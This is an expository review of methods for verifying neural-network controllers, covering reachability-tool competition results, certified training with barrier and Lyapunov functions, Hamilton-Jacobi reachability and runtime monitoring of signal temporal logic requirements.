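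immrax reported results for only five benchmarks. It had the fastest proof for cruise control, at 0.12 seconds, but it assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of once per control period.

The choice of method matters a lot for the quadrotor. Its position and velocity are initially uncertain by 0.4 in each direction, and it must reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within five seconds. CORA proved that it does in 33 seconds of computation. CROWN-Reach had to split the set of starting states into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after the range of each of the six uncertain variables was shrunk by a factor of 100, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

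A proof also depends on the software that produces it. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that the reachable sets CORA computed for a 12-variable quadrotor did not contain all the simulated runs, so the sets were not valid over-approximations. The 2026 result comes from a later version of CORA, and CROWN-Reach gave the same verdict using a different method, which makes an error less likely.

On the cart-pole benchmark, where a cart balances a pole, CORA's proof covers only about 2.6 percent of the original set of starting states, because CORA's developers reduced the range of each of the four state variables to 40 percent of its full width (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026).

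Even a complete proof may cover only a small region. The simple car starts somewhere in a square with sides of 0.05, with its heading and speed each known to within 0.01. Covering a 10-by-10 square with such regions would take 40,000 proofs. CORA takes 8 seconds per proof, so this would take nearly four days for one narrow range of headings and speeds.

Showing that a controller violates a requirement is usually easier than proving that it meets one. The double pendulum has a second network, labelled "more robust", that must meet a stricter requirement. CROWN-Reach simulated the system from one corner of the start set, where all four state variables equal 1.3, and showed that this network violates the requirement.

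In another benchmark, nine small networks advise a pilot who is descending towards an intruder about 130 feet below. The pilot may respond to each instruction with any of several accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked two simplified cases, in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the worst one. With the same networks and an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, both tools proved that the aircraft avoids the danger zone in the first case and found a violation in the second.

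The competition used the same benchmarks in 2025, and the set of solved problems hardly changed. The main improvement was speed. For example, JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum took 14 minutes instead of 40.

### Which of these controllers used reinforcement learning

Sasaki and colleagues name reinforcement learning as the training method for only two of the 12 benchmarks, spacecraft docking and robot navigation. Many of the other networks learned to imitate an existing controller, including both networks for the double pendulum and one of the three for the cart on a spring. The competition report gives no training method for the quadrotor or the cart-pole.

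The two reinforcement learning benchmarks are among the hardest. Docking is unsolved, and verifying the standard navigation controller took CORA longer than any other proof in the competition. Two benchmarks are too few to show that reinforcement learning causes the difficulty, especially since they also differ from the others in their plants, requirements and network sizes.

### Spacecraft docking

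In the docking benchmark, an active spacecraft called the deputy approaches a passive one called the chief. The state consists of the deputy's position (x, y) and velocity (v_x, v_y) relative to the chief. Once a second, the network outputs a thrust force along each axis. It has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, with the smooth activation function tanh, and about 67,000 weights. The plant model is linear.

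For 40 seconds, the deputy must obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the chief:

√(v_x² + v_y²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n·√(x² + y²)

Here n = 0.001027 radians per second is the chief's orbital rate. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) explains that such a limit forces the deputy to slow down as it approaches, so it can dock safely.

The deputy starts with x and y between 70 and 106 metres and each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second, so its highest starting speed is 0.28√2 = 0.396 metres per second. The nearest starting position is 70√2 = 99.0 metres from the chief, where the speed limit is 0.2 + 2 × 0.001027 × 99.0 = 0.403 metres per second. The deputy can therefore start within 0.007 metres per second of that limit.

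If the deputy heads for the chief at full starting speed without using its thrusters, it breaks the speed limit after about 11 seconds, because the limit falls as it gets closer. A braking force of only about 0.008 newtons is enough to slow the 12-kilogram deputy as fast as the limit falls. Proving that the deputy brakes enough is much harder than the braking itself. If a tool can't rule out a forward push of 0.08 newtons during the first second, the speed it computes for the deputy exceeds the limit, whatever the network actually does.

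CORA failed after 95 seconds because its reachable set grew too large, although its simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach also failed on the full start set, but it found a proof in 7 seconds after its developers halved the range of both velocity components. In the reduced set, the highest starting speed is 0.198 metres per second, and the smallest starting margin is 0.205, about 28 times as large as in the full set.

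Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, which is unlike any other requirement in the competition. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because JuliaReach's proof for slower starts uses the same one. Wang and colleagues also proved a similar requirement with three tools, over 120 control steps. Their network had only 64 neurons per layer, and the deputy started in a square 2 metres wide with a single known velocity and a margin of about 0.075 metres per second. In the competition problem, the small margin, the wide range of starting velocities and the larger network probably all contribute to the difficulty.

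Even a complete proof would cover only the beginning of the approach, because the benchmark lasts 40 seconds and a deputy that obeys the speed limit needs more than five and a half minutes to reach the chief from the nearest corner.

Some researchers have made the problem easier by changing the controller. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes a docking network designed for verification, with 20 neurons per hidden layer instead of 256 and ReLUs instead of tanh. The smaller layers cut the weights between the two hidden layers from 65,536 to 400. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps the plant but uses a conventional linear controller with a bounded correction from a network trained by supervised learning. Results for these controllers do not apply to the controller in the original benchmark.

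### CLIPPER's results in discrete time

CLIPPER, the branch-and-bound algorithm of Akinwande and colleagues, does not solve docking either. They tested it on 12 problems from nine of the 2025 benchmarks, leaving out vertical collision avoidance, the double pendulum and the cart-pole. A proof in discrete time does not cover the motion between control steps.

They report that CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, more than any other tool. It proved the requirement for six of them. For the other four, simulated runs indicate that the requirement fails, and CLIPPER received credit for computing the reachable sets. The following counts, taken from their results, separate these two kinds of result.

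| Tool | Requirements proved | Sets computed where the requirement fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| CORA | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| immrax | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| OvertPoly | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| OVERTVerify | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| CROWN-Reach | 1 | 3 | 4 |

OvertPoly and OVERTVerify are older tools that translate the control loop into an optimisation problem with integer variables. They can't handle most of these benchmarks because they require ReLU networks.

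CLIPPER therefore leads CORA by only one proof, for the rotating rigid body. It was much faster than CORA on cruise control (0.5 seconds against 60) but slower on the simple car (79 seconds against 13). The comparison may also favour CLIPPER, which was designed for discrete time. Akinwande and colleagues had to modify CROWN-Reach to work in discrete time, and otherwise kept the settings that the competing teams had chosen for continuous time. In the competition, CROWN-Reach proved the cruise-control requirement in 2.9 seconds, but the modified version failed to prove it.

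No tool solved the docking or quadrotor problem in discrete time, although CORA and CROWN-Reach had both proved the quadrotor's requirement in continuous time. Akinwande and colleagues count both problems among those whose requirements hold. For docking, the only evidence is simulated runs, since nobody has a proof that covers the full set of starting states.

### How training affects what a tool can prove

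The navigation benchmark tests whether a different training method makes a controller easier to verify. A robot starts in a square 0.2 units wide, must avoid an obstacle, and must be inside a goal region after 6 seconds. A network sets the robot's turning rate and acceleration every 0.2 seconds. The benchmark includes two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other with set-based reinforcement learning, which trains on whole sets of states.

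| Tool | Standard network | Set-trained network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s | Sasaki and colleagues |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s | Sasaki and colleagues |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 s | Sasaki and colleagues |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | not reported | 33 s | Sasaki and colleagues |
| CLIPPER (discrete time) | 865 s | 106 s | Akinwande and colleagues |

Both networks meet the requirement, so both would pass test runs from the permitted starting states. Proving that they meet it takes much more work for the standard network. CORA was about 180 times faster on the set-trained network, and it could verify the standard one only by repeatedly splitting the set of starting states. CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes for the standard network and 25 for the set-trained one.

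#### Set-based reinforcement learning

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, developed this approach for supervised learning. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. DDPG trains a controller network together with a second network, the critic, which predicts the future return Q of taking a command in a given state. The simpler version of their method works as follows:

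1. Put a box around the current state s that contains every state within a distance ε in each variable.
2. Pass the whole box through the controller, using zonotopes, to get a set that contains every command it could give.
3. Apply the command at the centre c of this set to the plant, and store the reward and the next state.
4. Adjust the controller's weights to increase Q(s, c) − (η/ε)·(ln w₁ + ln w₂ + …), where w₁, w₂ and so on are the widths of the set in each command, and η sets the strength of the penalty.

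If ε is 0.1 and the command changes by 4 units for each unit of change in the state, the set of commands is 0.8 wide. Halving the controller's sensitivity halves the width and raises the objective by 0.69·η/ε, so training favours the less sensitive controller unless the critic predicts a larger loss of return.

The penalty applies to the computed set, which includes both the real variation in the commands and the over-approximation error, so training tends to reduce both. This helps closed-loop verification because a narrower set of commands leads to a narrower set of next states, and the benefit carries over to later steps.

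Wendl and colleagues evaluated the method on navigation, an inverted pendulum and two quadrotor tasks, with five random seeds. They used CORA to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the return when the controller's measurements are wrong by up to a given amount. In the best case, they could verify the set-trained controllers with measurement errors 9 times as large as for the other controllers.

They also compared it with adversarial training, which exposes the controller to individual measurement errors chosen to mislead it. This improved performance against the kind of error used in training. However, the guaranteed lower bound was no better than with standard training, so a network that resists every attack its developers try can still be hard to verify.

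Koller, Ladner and Althoff also develop CORA, so their training could have produced networks that suit CORA in particular. Results from other tools make this unlikely. In a separate test by Wendl and colleagues, NNV, which does not rely on zonotopes in the same way, verified the set-trained navigation controller in 1,903 seconds but could not verify the standard one. The speedups are based on very few networks, since the competition has only one of each kind.

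The method slows training. On the navigation task, ten rounds took 4.4 seconds instead of 2.4, and 12.4 seconds when the critic also worked with sets. It can also make controllers overcautious. One of the quadrotors reached its target more slowly, and with small measurement errors its guaranteed performance was worse than that of less cautious controllers. An engineer still has to verify the finished controller. No current tool can do this for the simulated hopping robot that Wendl and colleagues also tried, so they could only test its controller against random errors and deliberate attacks.

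### What limits the tools

Wang and colleagues name three main obstacles to verifying larger systems: the number of state variables, the length of the control period and the number of control steps. The later results support this list, but they suggest that the difficulty also depends on the requirement being verified.

Describing and splitting sets takes more computation as the number of state variables grows. A cubic polynomial has up to 35 terms in four variables and up to 455 in 12. But the number of variables alone does not predict difficulty well. CORA handled the 12-variable quadrotor in half a minute, while docking and the cart-pole, with four variables each, remain unsolved for their full start sets.

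The number of control steps is the time horizon divided by the control period, so a fast controller is hard to verify even over a short time. The cart-pole's network runs 50 times a second, which gives 500 steps in 10 seconds. If each step made the computed set just 1 percent too wide, the set would be 1.6 times too wide after 50 steps and about 145 times too wide after 500. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high frequency is why most tools fail on the cart-pole. Longer control periods don't necessarily help, because the plant moves further between commands and the tool has to track more complicated motion within each step.

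When the safety margin is narrow, even a slightly over-approximated reachable set makes the proof fail. The cart-pole, for example, has to end up within 0.001 of its target position and angle, and the docking deputy may start within 0.007 metres per second of its speed limit. Nonlinear requirements make proofs harder still, because a tool may have to approximate the safety limit as well as the reachable set.

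The size of the network has probably mattered less so far. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* on a competition for tools that analyse a network without a plant. Its benchmarks include VGG-16, an image classifier with more than 100 million weights. The winner was α,β-CROWN, the verifier on which CROWN-Reach builds. But when Wang and colleagues combined an earlier version of α,β-CROWN with a separate tool for the plant, the combination proved none of the requirements in their comparison, even on networks with two layers of 20 neurons. It bounded each network's output well but did not preserve how the commands depended on the state.

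The competition results don't show how well the tools would perform on a closed loop with a network of that size. The organisers suggest adding larger networks, more complex plants and harder requirements in future years.

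## Proving safety with barrier and Lyapunov functions

Reachability analysis proves safety only up to a fixed time, but a certificate avoids this limit. A certificate is a function of the state that must satisfy an inequality over one step of the closed loop, from every state in some region. If the plant starts in the region and no single step can take it out, it never leaves. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, note that such a proof does not require reasoning about multi-step runs, because it covers every state in the region.

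### Barrier functions

Control theorists call a set of states invariant if the closed loop can never leave it. A barrier function h proves that a set is invariant. It must be zero or positive at every permitted starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and it must satisfy

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x) for every x with h(x) ≥ 0 and every permitted disturbance

where x⁺ is the state one step later and α is a number between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is never negative, so h(x⁺) isn't either, and the same argument applies to the next step. The plant may approach the boundary, where h is zero, but it cannot cross it. In continuous time, the inequality limits the rate of change instead. Li and colleagues give this version in their 2026 tutorial on α,β-CROWN: h may fall no faster than α·h per second, so it has to stop falling by the time it reaches zero.

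In the one-dimensional example of the reachability section, the plant was x⁺ = x + 0.5u and the network always output u = −x. With a disturbance w, the closed loop becomes x⁺ = 0.5x + w. With the safety limit |x| ≤ 1, h(x) = 1 − |x|. If |w| is at most 0.4, then any state within the limit gives |x⁺| ≤ 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so the safe set is invariant. The barrier function also satisfies h(x⁺) ≥ 0.5·h(x) + 0.1, so the inequality holds with α = 0.5.

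If |w| can be as large as 0.6, the set is not invariant, because the state x = 1 can move to 1.1. A short test might miss this. Starting from x = 0, even the most harmful disturbances produce the states 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so the state does not leave the set until the third step.

The margin of a safety requirement usually can't serve as a barrier function. For example, the cruise-control margin is D_rel − 10 − 1.4·v_ego. Suppose it reaches zero while the car ahead is 15 metres per second slower. The gap is shrinking by 15 metres every second, so the following car would have to brake at 15/1.4, or about 10.7, metres per second squared to keep the margin from turning negative. Few cars can brake that hard, so a violation was already unavoidable a moment earlier, when the margin was still positive. A valid barrier function has to exclude those earlier states too.

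### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function lets the plant wander anywhere inside the safe set. To prove that the plant also settles at a target state, engineers use a Lyapunov function V. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it shrinks at every step:

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

with κ between 0 and 1. After k steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value, so the plant has to approach the target. Energy often works as a Lyapunov function for mechanical systems, since a pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still.

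Without the disturbance, V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function for the example, with κ = 0.5. A persistent disturbance prevents the plant from settling exactly, but a theorem in the tutorial by Li and colleagues covers this case. If the disturbance adds at most ν to V in each step, so that V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ν, then a plant that starts with V ≤ ρ stays within that bound as long as ν/κ ≤ ρ. In the example ρ is 1, so the condition holds for a disturbance of 0.4, where ν/κ is 0.8, but fails for a disturbance of 0.6, where ν/κ is 1.2.

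The states from which the plant settles at the target form its region of attraction. To certify part of this region, an engineer picks a box B around the target and a level ρ, and a verifier checks that every x in B satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and x⁺ ∈ B

The certified region is the set of states in B with V below ρ. The condition x⁺ ∈ B is necessary because the verifier has checked only states inside B, so the proof does not cover a trajectory that leaves it.

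Reinforcement learning can supply a candidate for V. Suppose the controller minimises a penalty r that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and let v(x) be the total future penalty from state x. Then v(x) = r + v(x⁺), so v falls by r at every step. With a discount factor γ, the equation becomes v(x) = r + γ·v(x⁺), and v falls only where r is greater than (1 − γ)·v(x). The network that predicts future penalties also only approximates v, so the candidate still needs checking.

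In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues used this kind of candidate in an early combination of reinforcement learning and Lyapunov functions. They started with a weak controller that could balance a simulated pendulum near the upright position, and collected data only where the current certificate indicated that the pendulum would recover. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown and the pendulum had never fallen. Their guarantee was probabilistic because they used a statistical model for the unknown part of the plant. They also checked the inequality on a grid of states, which becomes impractical with many state variables.

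### Training a certificate against a verifier

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperlyve* that no universal method exists for finding a Lyapunov function for a nonlinear plant. If the plant's equations are polynomials, sum-of-squares programming, an established optimisation method, can search for a polynomial Lyapunov function, but there may not be one. Yarbrough and colleagues give the example ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂. Every run of this plant settles at zero, yet it has no polynomial Lyapunov function, although ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² is a valid non-polynomial one.

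Neural networks can represent a much wider range of functions, so researchers now often train one as the certificate, usually together with the controller. The standard procedure is a loop:

1. Choose an initial controller and an initial certificate network.
2. Sample states and train on a penalty such as ReLU(V(x⁺) − V(x) + δ), which is zero wherever V falls by at least δ.
3. Ask a verifier whether any state in the region breaks the inequality.
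4. If the verifier returns such a state, add it to the training data and go back to step 2. If it proves that there is none, the certificate is valid.

The loop is not guaranteed to finish, so developers also set a time limit. In the one-dimensional example with disturbances up to 0.6, the verifier might return x = 1 and w = 0.6. Training could then strengthen the controller to u = −1.2x. The closed loop becomes x⁺ = 0.4x + w, and since 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, the set |x| ≤ 1 is now invariant, with no margin.

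Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, report that training the controller and the certificate V from random weights often fails, so they first train the controller to imitate a conventional linear one. They also build V so that it is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, whatever its weights are. For example, V can be half the squared distance between G(x) and G(0), where G is a network that never maps two different states to the same point. The verifier then has to check only that V falls.

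#### Checking the inequality

Most of the work in these methods is verification. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a candidate Lyapunov function made of ReLUs is co-NP-complete. A single state that violates the Lyapunov conditions refutes the candidate, but no known algorithm can quickly confirm in every case that no such state exists.

Their tool, Hyperlyve, uses the fact that a ReLU network is flat within each of many small regions. To confirm that V is positive throughout a region, Hyperlyve only needs to check V at the corners. The slope of V is also constant within each region, so the only nonlinear part of the remaining check comes from the plant. In one illustration, a candidate V with eight neurons divides the state space into 16 regions, and Hyperlyve finds violations in ten of them. The method requires smooth closed-loop equations, which generally rules out controllers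 that contain ReLUs.

Earlier work mostly relied on dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear inequalities. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues instead bounded the barrier function, its slope and the plant with linear functions. Their method took 1.7 seconds on one benchmark, compared with 635 seconds for dReal. Their hardest case took 36 minutes and about three million subdivisions of the state space.

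Vertovec and colleagues verify control barrier functions, which guarantee that at every safe state some available command would keep the plant safe. Such a function can help correct a controller's commands, but it doesn't show that a trained network chooses a safe command on its own. To prove that, the verifier has to put the network's output, π(x), into the barrier inequality.

### What current tools have certified

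Training on counterexamples removes individual violations but doesn't tighten the verifier's bounds. Shi and colleagues therefore train on the bounds, an approach Li and colleagues call certified training in their tutorial. During training, Shi and colleagues' method uses branch-and-bound to split the states into boxes, computes an upper limit on the violation in each box, and adjusts the controller and the certificate to lower those limits. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million during an hour and a half of training. By the end, 95.6 percent of them needed no further splitting, and α,β-CROWN proved the rest.

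The table compares this with earlier controllers trained on counterexamples. Each entry gives the verification time and the share of the region of interest that the certificate covers, calculated from the volumes Shi and colleagues report. With output feedback, the controller receives only sensor readings, so the state also includes the errors in its estimate of the plant's state.

| Plant | State variables | Counterexample training | Certified training |
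|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s, 41.5% | 1.8 s, 87.7% |
| Vehicle following a path, large torque | 2 | 39 s, 50.8% | 3.0 s, 57.8% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2.2 min, 0.23% | 2.7 s, 8.4% |
| Aircraft with vertical take-off | 6 | no model available | 16 s, 0.9% |
| Planar drone | 6 | 1.1 h, 0.06% | 49 s, 1.0% |
| Planar drone, output feedback | 8 | 8.9 h, 0.0007% | 0.8 h, 0.11% |

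Most of the counterexample results come from *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024). The times for certified training are for a verifier that starts from the boxes created during training. Without those boxes, verification of the drone with output feedback did not finish in 12 hours. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues cite a smaller, fivefold speedup for the drone without output feedback.

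The cart-pole result shows the advantage of a proof with no time limit. Reachability tools struggled with a cart-pole over 500 control steps, whereas this proof does not depend on the number of steps. The two results are not directly comparable, however, because the controllers and requirements differ, and Shi and colleagues trained their controller to be easy to verify.

Continuous-time plants are harder to certify, because the verifier has to bound the slope of V multiplied by the plant's rate of change. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extended α,β-CROWN to bound this product. The extended verifier took about 4 seconds on each of the paper's two-dimensional plants, while dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. The cart-pole took 21 hours, and its certified region was more than 300 times as large as the best earlier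 one.

For plants with six state variables, they could not prove that every run starting in the region settles. They did prove that one planar drone can never leave a smaller region, where V ≤ 0.2. A run would have to cross the thin shell where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001 to escape, so they only had to check that shell. Even this check took 58 hours. They tested a drone with 12 state variables but did not prove that it always settles. More than a million simulated runs all settled, but a longer search still often found states that broke the inequality.

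Mistakes in the set-up can also invalidate a proof. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang and colleagues with popularising training controllers and Lyapunov functions together in 2019. Li and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the 2019 method did not ensure that the controller outputs the right command at the target. The plant would then drift away, so the claimed proof that it settles there is unsound.

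These results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because Shi and colleagues trained each controller together with its certificate, without a reward function. If a controller has already been trained by reinforcement learning and must stay fixed, the loop can change only the certificate, which leaves fewer ways to remove a violation. The proofs for the controllers in the table also assume discrete time and no disturbances to the plant.

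### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does not require anyone to guess a certificate. It computes the largest safe set directly, by solving an equation over the whole state space. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe the method. Let l(x) be a safety margin that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at failures. Let M(x, t) be the smallest margin that occurs between time t and the end time T, if the plant is at x at time t, the controller gives the best possible commands and the disturbances are the worst possible. The solver starts from M(x, T) = l(x) and works backwards in time using

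min{ ∂M/∂t + H, l(x) − M } = 0, with H = max over u of min over d of ∇M · f(x, u, d)

where d is the disturbance. At each state, either the smallest margin occurs right now, so M = l(x), or it occurs later and M stays constant along the run. The plant can stay safe from exactly those states where M is positive at the start. For a controller that is already trained, the command is fixed at π(x), so there is no maximum over u. M is then the robustness of the formula "always l(x) > 0" under the worst disturbances.

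In the one-dimensional example with disturbances up to 0.6, the plant is guaranteed to satisfy |x| ≤ 1 after one step only if it starts with 0.5|x| + 0.6 ≤ 1, or |x| ≤ 0.8. To be safe for two steps, it has to reach that smaller set after one step, which requires |x| ≤ 0.4. For three steps, the condition is 0.5|x| + 0.6 ≤ 0.4, which no state satisfies. The largest set that stays safe forever is therefore empty, so no barrier function exists for this controller. With disturbances up to 0.4, the set |x| ≤ 1 doesn't shrink, which means that every state in it stays safe forever.

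The drawback is that the usual solvers store M on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, a plant with two variables needs 10,000 points, one with four needs 100 million, and one with six needs a trillion, or about 8 terabytes of memory for a single copy of M. The drone with 12 variables would need 10²⁴ points. Lin and colleagues' aircraft example, in which a plane follows the centre line of a taxiway, has only three state variables.

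They also consider errors in the controller's estimate of the state. For a neural network controller, they use a network verifier to bound the commands the controller could give under any permitted error, then assume the plant receives the worst command within those bounds. This over-approximation is sound, but the resulting safe set is no longer the largest possible.

### Missing certificates, small regions and deadlines

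A failed search for a certificate is weak evidence about the plant, because a certificate may exist that the network can't represent or that training didn't find. Lin and colleagues raise this as an objection to barrier functions in general. For small plants, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability answers the objection because it can show whether a safe set exists. For larger plants, the best available response is a more flexible certificate or better training data, but neither guarantees success. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check the certificate only near the states that the plant reaches during operation, instead of proving it over the whole state space.

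A valid certificate may also cover too small a region to be useful. Training can satisfy the Lyapunov inequality trivially by making V so large that almost no state lies below ρ. Shi and colleagues add a penalty when too few sampled states fall inside the region. Li and colleagues (2025) use Zubov's theorem, which describes a function that stays below 1 exactly on the true region of attraction and approaches 1 at its edge. They train V to resemble this function and enlarge the training region as simulated runs reach new states. Ledesma Martin and Pauli enlarge the certified region after training, without changing the networks, by checking successive rings of states around it. They have shown this only on plants with two state variables, and they leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, where V falls too slowly for a reliable numerical check.

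The percentages in the table make the regions look smaller than they are. A box that is 46 percent as wide as the region of interest in each of six dimensions fills only 1 percent of its volume. The true region of attraction can also be larger than the certified one. For the controller that levitates an iron ball in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), V also decreases at states well outside the certified region. But an engineer can rely only on the certified region, so it needs to contain every state in which the plant will start.

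A barrier function can prove that the levitating magnet never strays too far from its reference, but not that it returns within two seconds. A Lyapunov function with a known κ can sometimes bound the return time. Suppose the controller runs every 0.1 seconds, and V has to fall to 1 percent of its starting value for the magnet to be back within its tolerance. With κ = 0.1, this takes at most 44 steps, or 4.4 seconds, which is too long to guarantee the two-second deadline. Meeting the deadline within 20 steps requires κ to be at least 0.21. The plant may settle faster than the bound, so a smaller κ does not mean that the controller misses its deadline.

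Even a large κ doesn't cover every STL formula. When the reference jumps, the target moves, and the engineer has to prove that the plant's current state lies inside the certified region for the new target. A requirement to visit one region and then another needs a certificate for each stage and a proof that each stage ends where the next can begin. Engineers can add a clock to the state so that the safe set changes over time, but the clock adds a dimension, and the check already becomes difficult at six dimensions. Vertovec and colleagues leave certificates for reaching a goal to future work.

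## Monitoring the plant while the controller runs

Tests and proofs apply to a model of the plant and to the starting states and disturbances that engineers listed in advance. The actual plant may have worn tyres or a slow sensor, or face stronger winds than they allowed for. Some results leave room for failure even when the model is right. As Lindemann, Qin and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022), a system shown to be safe with probability 0.99 may still fail during the current run. Engineers therefore add a monitor, a component that observes the plant during operation and determines whether the run has met a requirement, violated it or done neither so far.

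*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) tests a PPO-trained controller that sets the throttle of a simulated F-16. The controller has to keep the airspeed within 5 percent of a target for the last 10 seconds of a one-minute run, and under its training conditions it did so in all 20 runs. Beirami and Islam then switched to a different aerodynamic model, capped the throttle, added sensor noise and delay, and changed the target partway through the run. They also tightened the tolerance to 2 percent over the last 5 seconds. The same controller met this requirement in only 12 of 20 runs. The stricter tolerance may explain part of the drop, but the largest error in the final window averaged only about 0.6 percent in the undisturbed runs, so the other changes probably mattered more. The average robustness of the 20 disturbed runs (the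 margin by which a run meets the requirement) was still slightly positive even though eight runs failed, so each run has to be checked separately.

### What the monitor should observe

Most safety requirements concern the plant, so the monitor must track the plant's state. In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, the networks commanded a sensible turn, but the aircraft was too slow to complete it in time. A monitor that checked only the networks' commands would have detected nothing wrong. Some monitors look for unusual network inputs, which can be a useful hint of trouble, but a network may handle an unfamiliar input well and a familiar one badly.

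The monitor should also not rely on the same measurements as the controller. Suppose a car's radar overstates the gap to the car ahead by 15 metres, so the network follows too closely. If the true margin is −3 metres, a monitor that uses the same radar computes a margin of 12 metres and reports no problem. A separate sensor, such as a camera, could reveal the discrepancy.

Shared software causes the same problem. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that sensor noise and gaps in sensor coverage carry over into the perception software's description of the scene. They recommend that this software report its uncertainty, and output "unknown" in conditions it was not designed for.

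### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

The robustness rules of STL need a complete run, but during operation the monitor has only the beginning of one. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) solves this by computing an interval that contains the final robustness of every possible continuation. The run will meet the requirement if the lower end of the interval is above zero, and has violated it if the upper end is below zero. Otherwise the verdict is what *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls "unknown".

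Take the requirement that a car's safety margin must never fall below 0 for 5 seconds. Let m be the lowest margin so far, c the current margin, and r the fastest rate at which the margin can fall. At time t, the final robustness lies in

[ min(m, c − r·(5 − t)), m ]

Suppose that after 2 seconds the lowest margin so far is 12 metres, the current margin is 14 metres, and the margin can fall by at most 5 metres per second. In the remaining 3 seconds it could drop by 15 metres, to −1. The final robustness therefore lies in [−1, 12], and the monitor cannot yet tell whether the run will meet the requirement. One second later the current margin is 13 metres and the lowest is still 12. The margin can now drop by at most 10 metres, to 3, so the interval is [3, 12]. The monitor can now report, 2 seconds before the run ends, that it will meet the requirement.

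This early verdict is reliable only if the limit of 5 metres per second is correct. The cruise-control margin, D_rel − 10 − 1.4·v_ego, falls at the closing speed plus 1.4 times the following car's acceleration. A closing speed of 3.6 metres per second and an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared are enough to reach the limit. An engineer who relies on the limit has to show that the margin can't fall faster than this in the time that remains.

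Deshmukh and colleagues don't assume such a limit. For every value not yet observed, they use the lowest and highest values the signal can take, and then apply the usual minimums and maximums. The lower end of the interval then stays negative until the fifth second, so the monitor can't confirm safety any earlier. It can still report a violation as soon as the margin drops below zero, because no later reading can undo the violation. For an "eventually" requirement, the monitor can confirm success early but can't confirm failure until the deadline.

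Nested requirements can take longer to decide. The levitating magnet must return to its tolerance range within two seconds and stay there for one. If the magnet is outside the range after two seconds and hasn't yet spent a full second inside, the monitor can report a violation. If it returned after 1.9 seconds, the monitor can't confirm that it stayed until 2.9 seconds have passed.

The calculation needs little enough computation to run alongside the plant. To find the smallest margin in a sliding one-second window, for example, the monitor can discard any reading that is larger than a later one, because the later one stays in the window longer. Deshmukh and colleagues used their method to stop simulations once the verdict was certain, which saved 10 to 20 percent of the simulation time in most of their experiments. The monitoring added less than 1 percent.

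#### Requirements that stay open

For some requirements, no monitor can reach a verdict. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) give the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant" in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*. A monitor can't report a violation while a request is waiting, because the grant may still come, and it can't confirm the requirement, because a later request may never receive a grant. If each grant must arrive within 5 time units, a monitor can detect a violation as soon as a request has waited too long, but it still can't confirm that all future requests will be granted in time.

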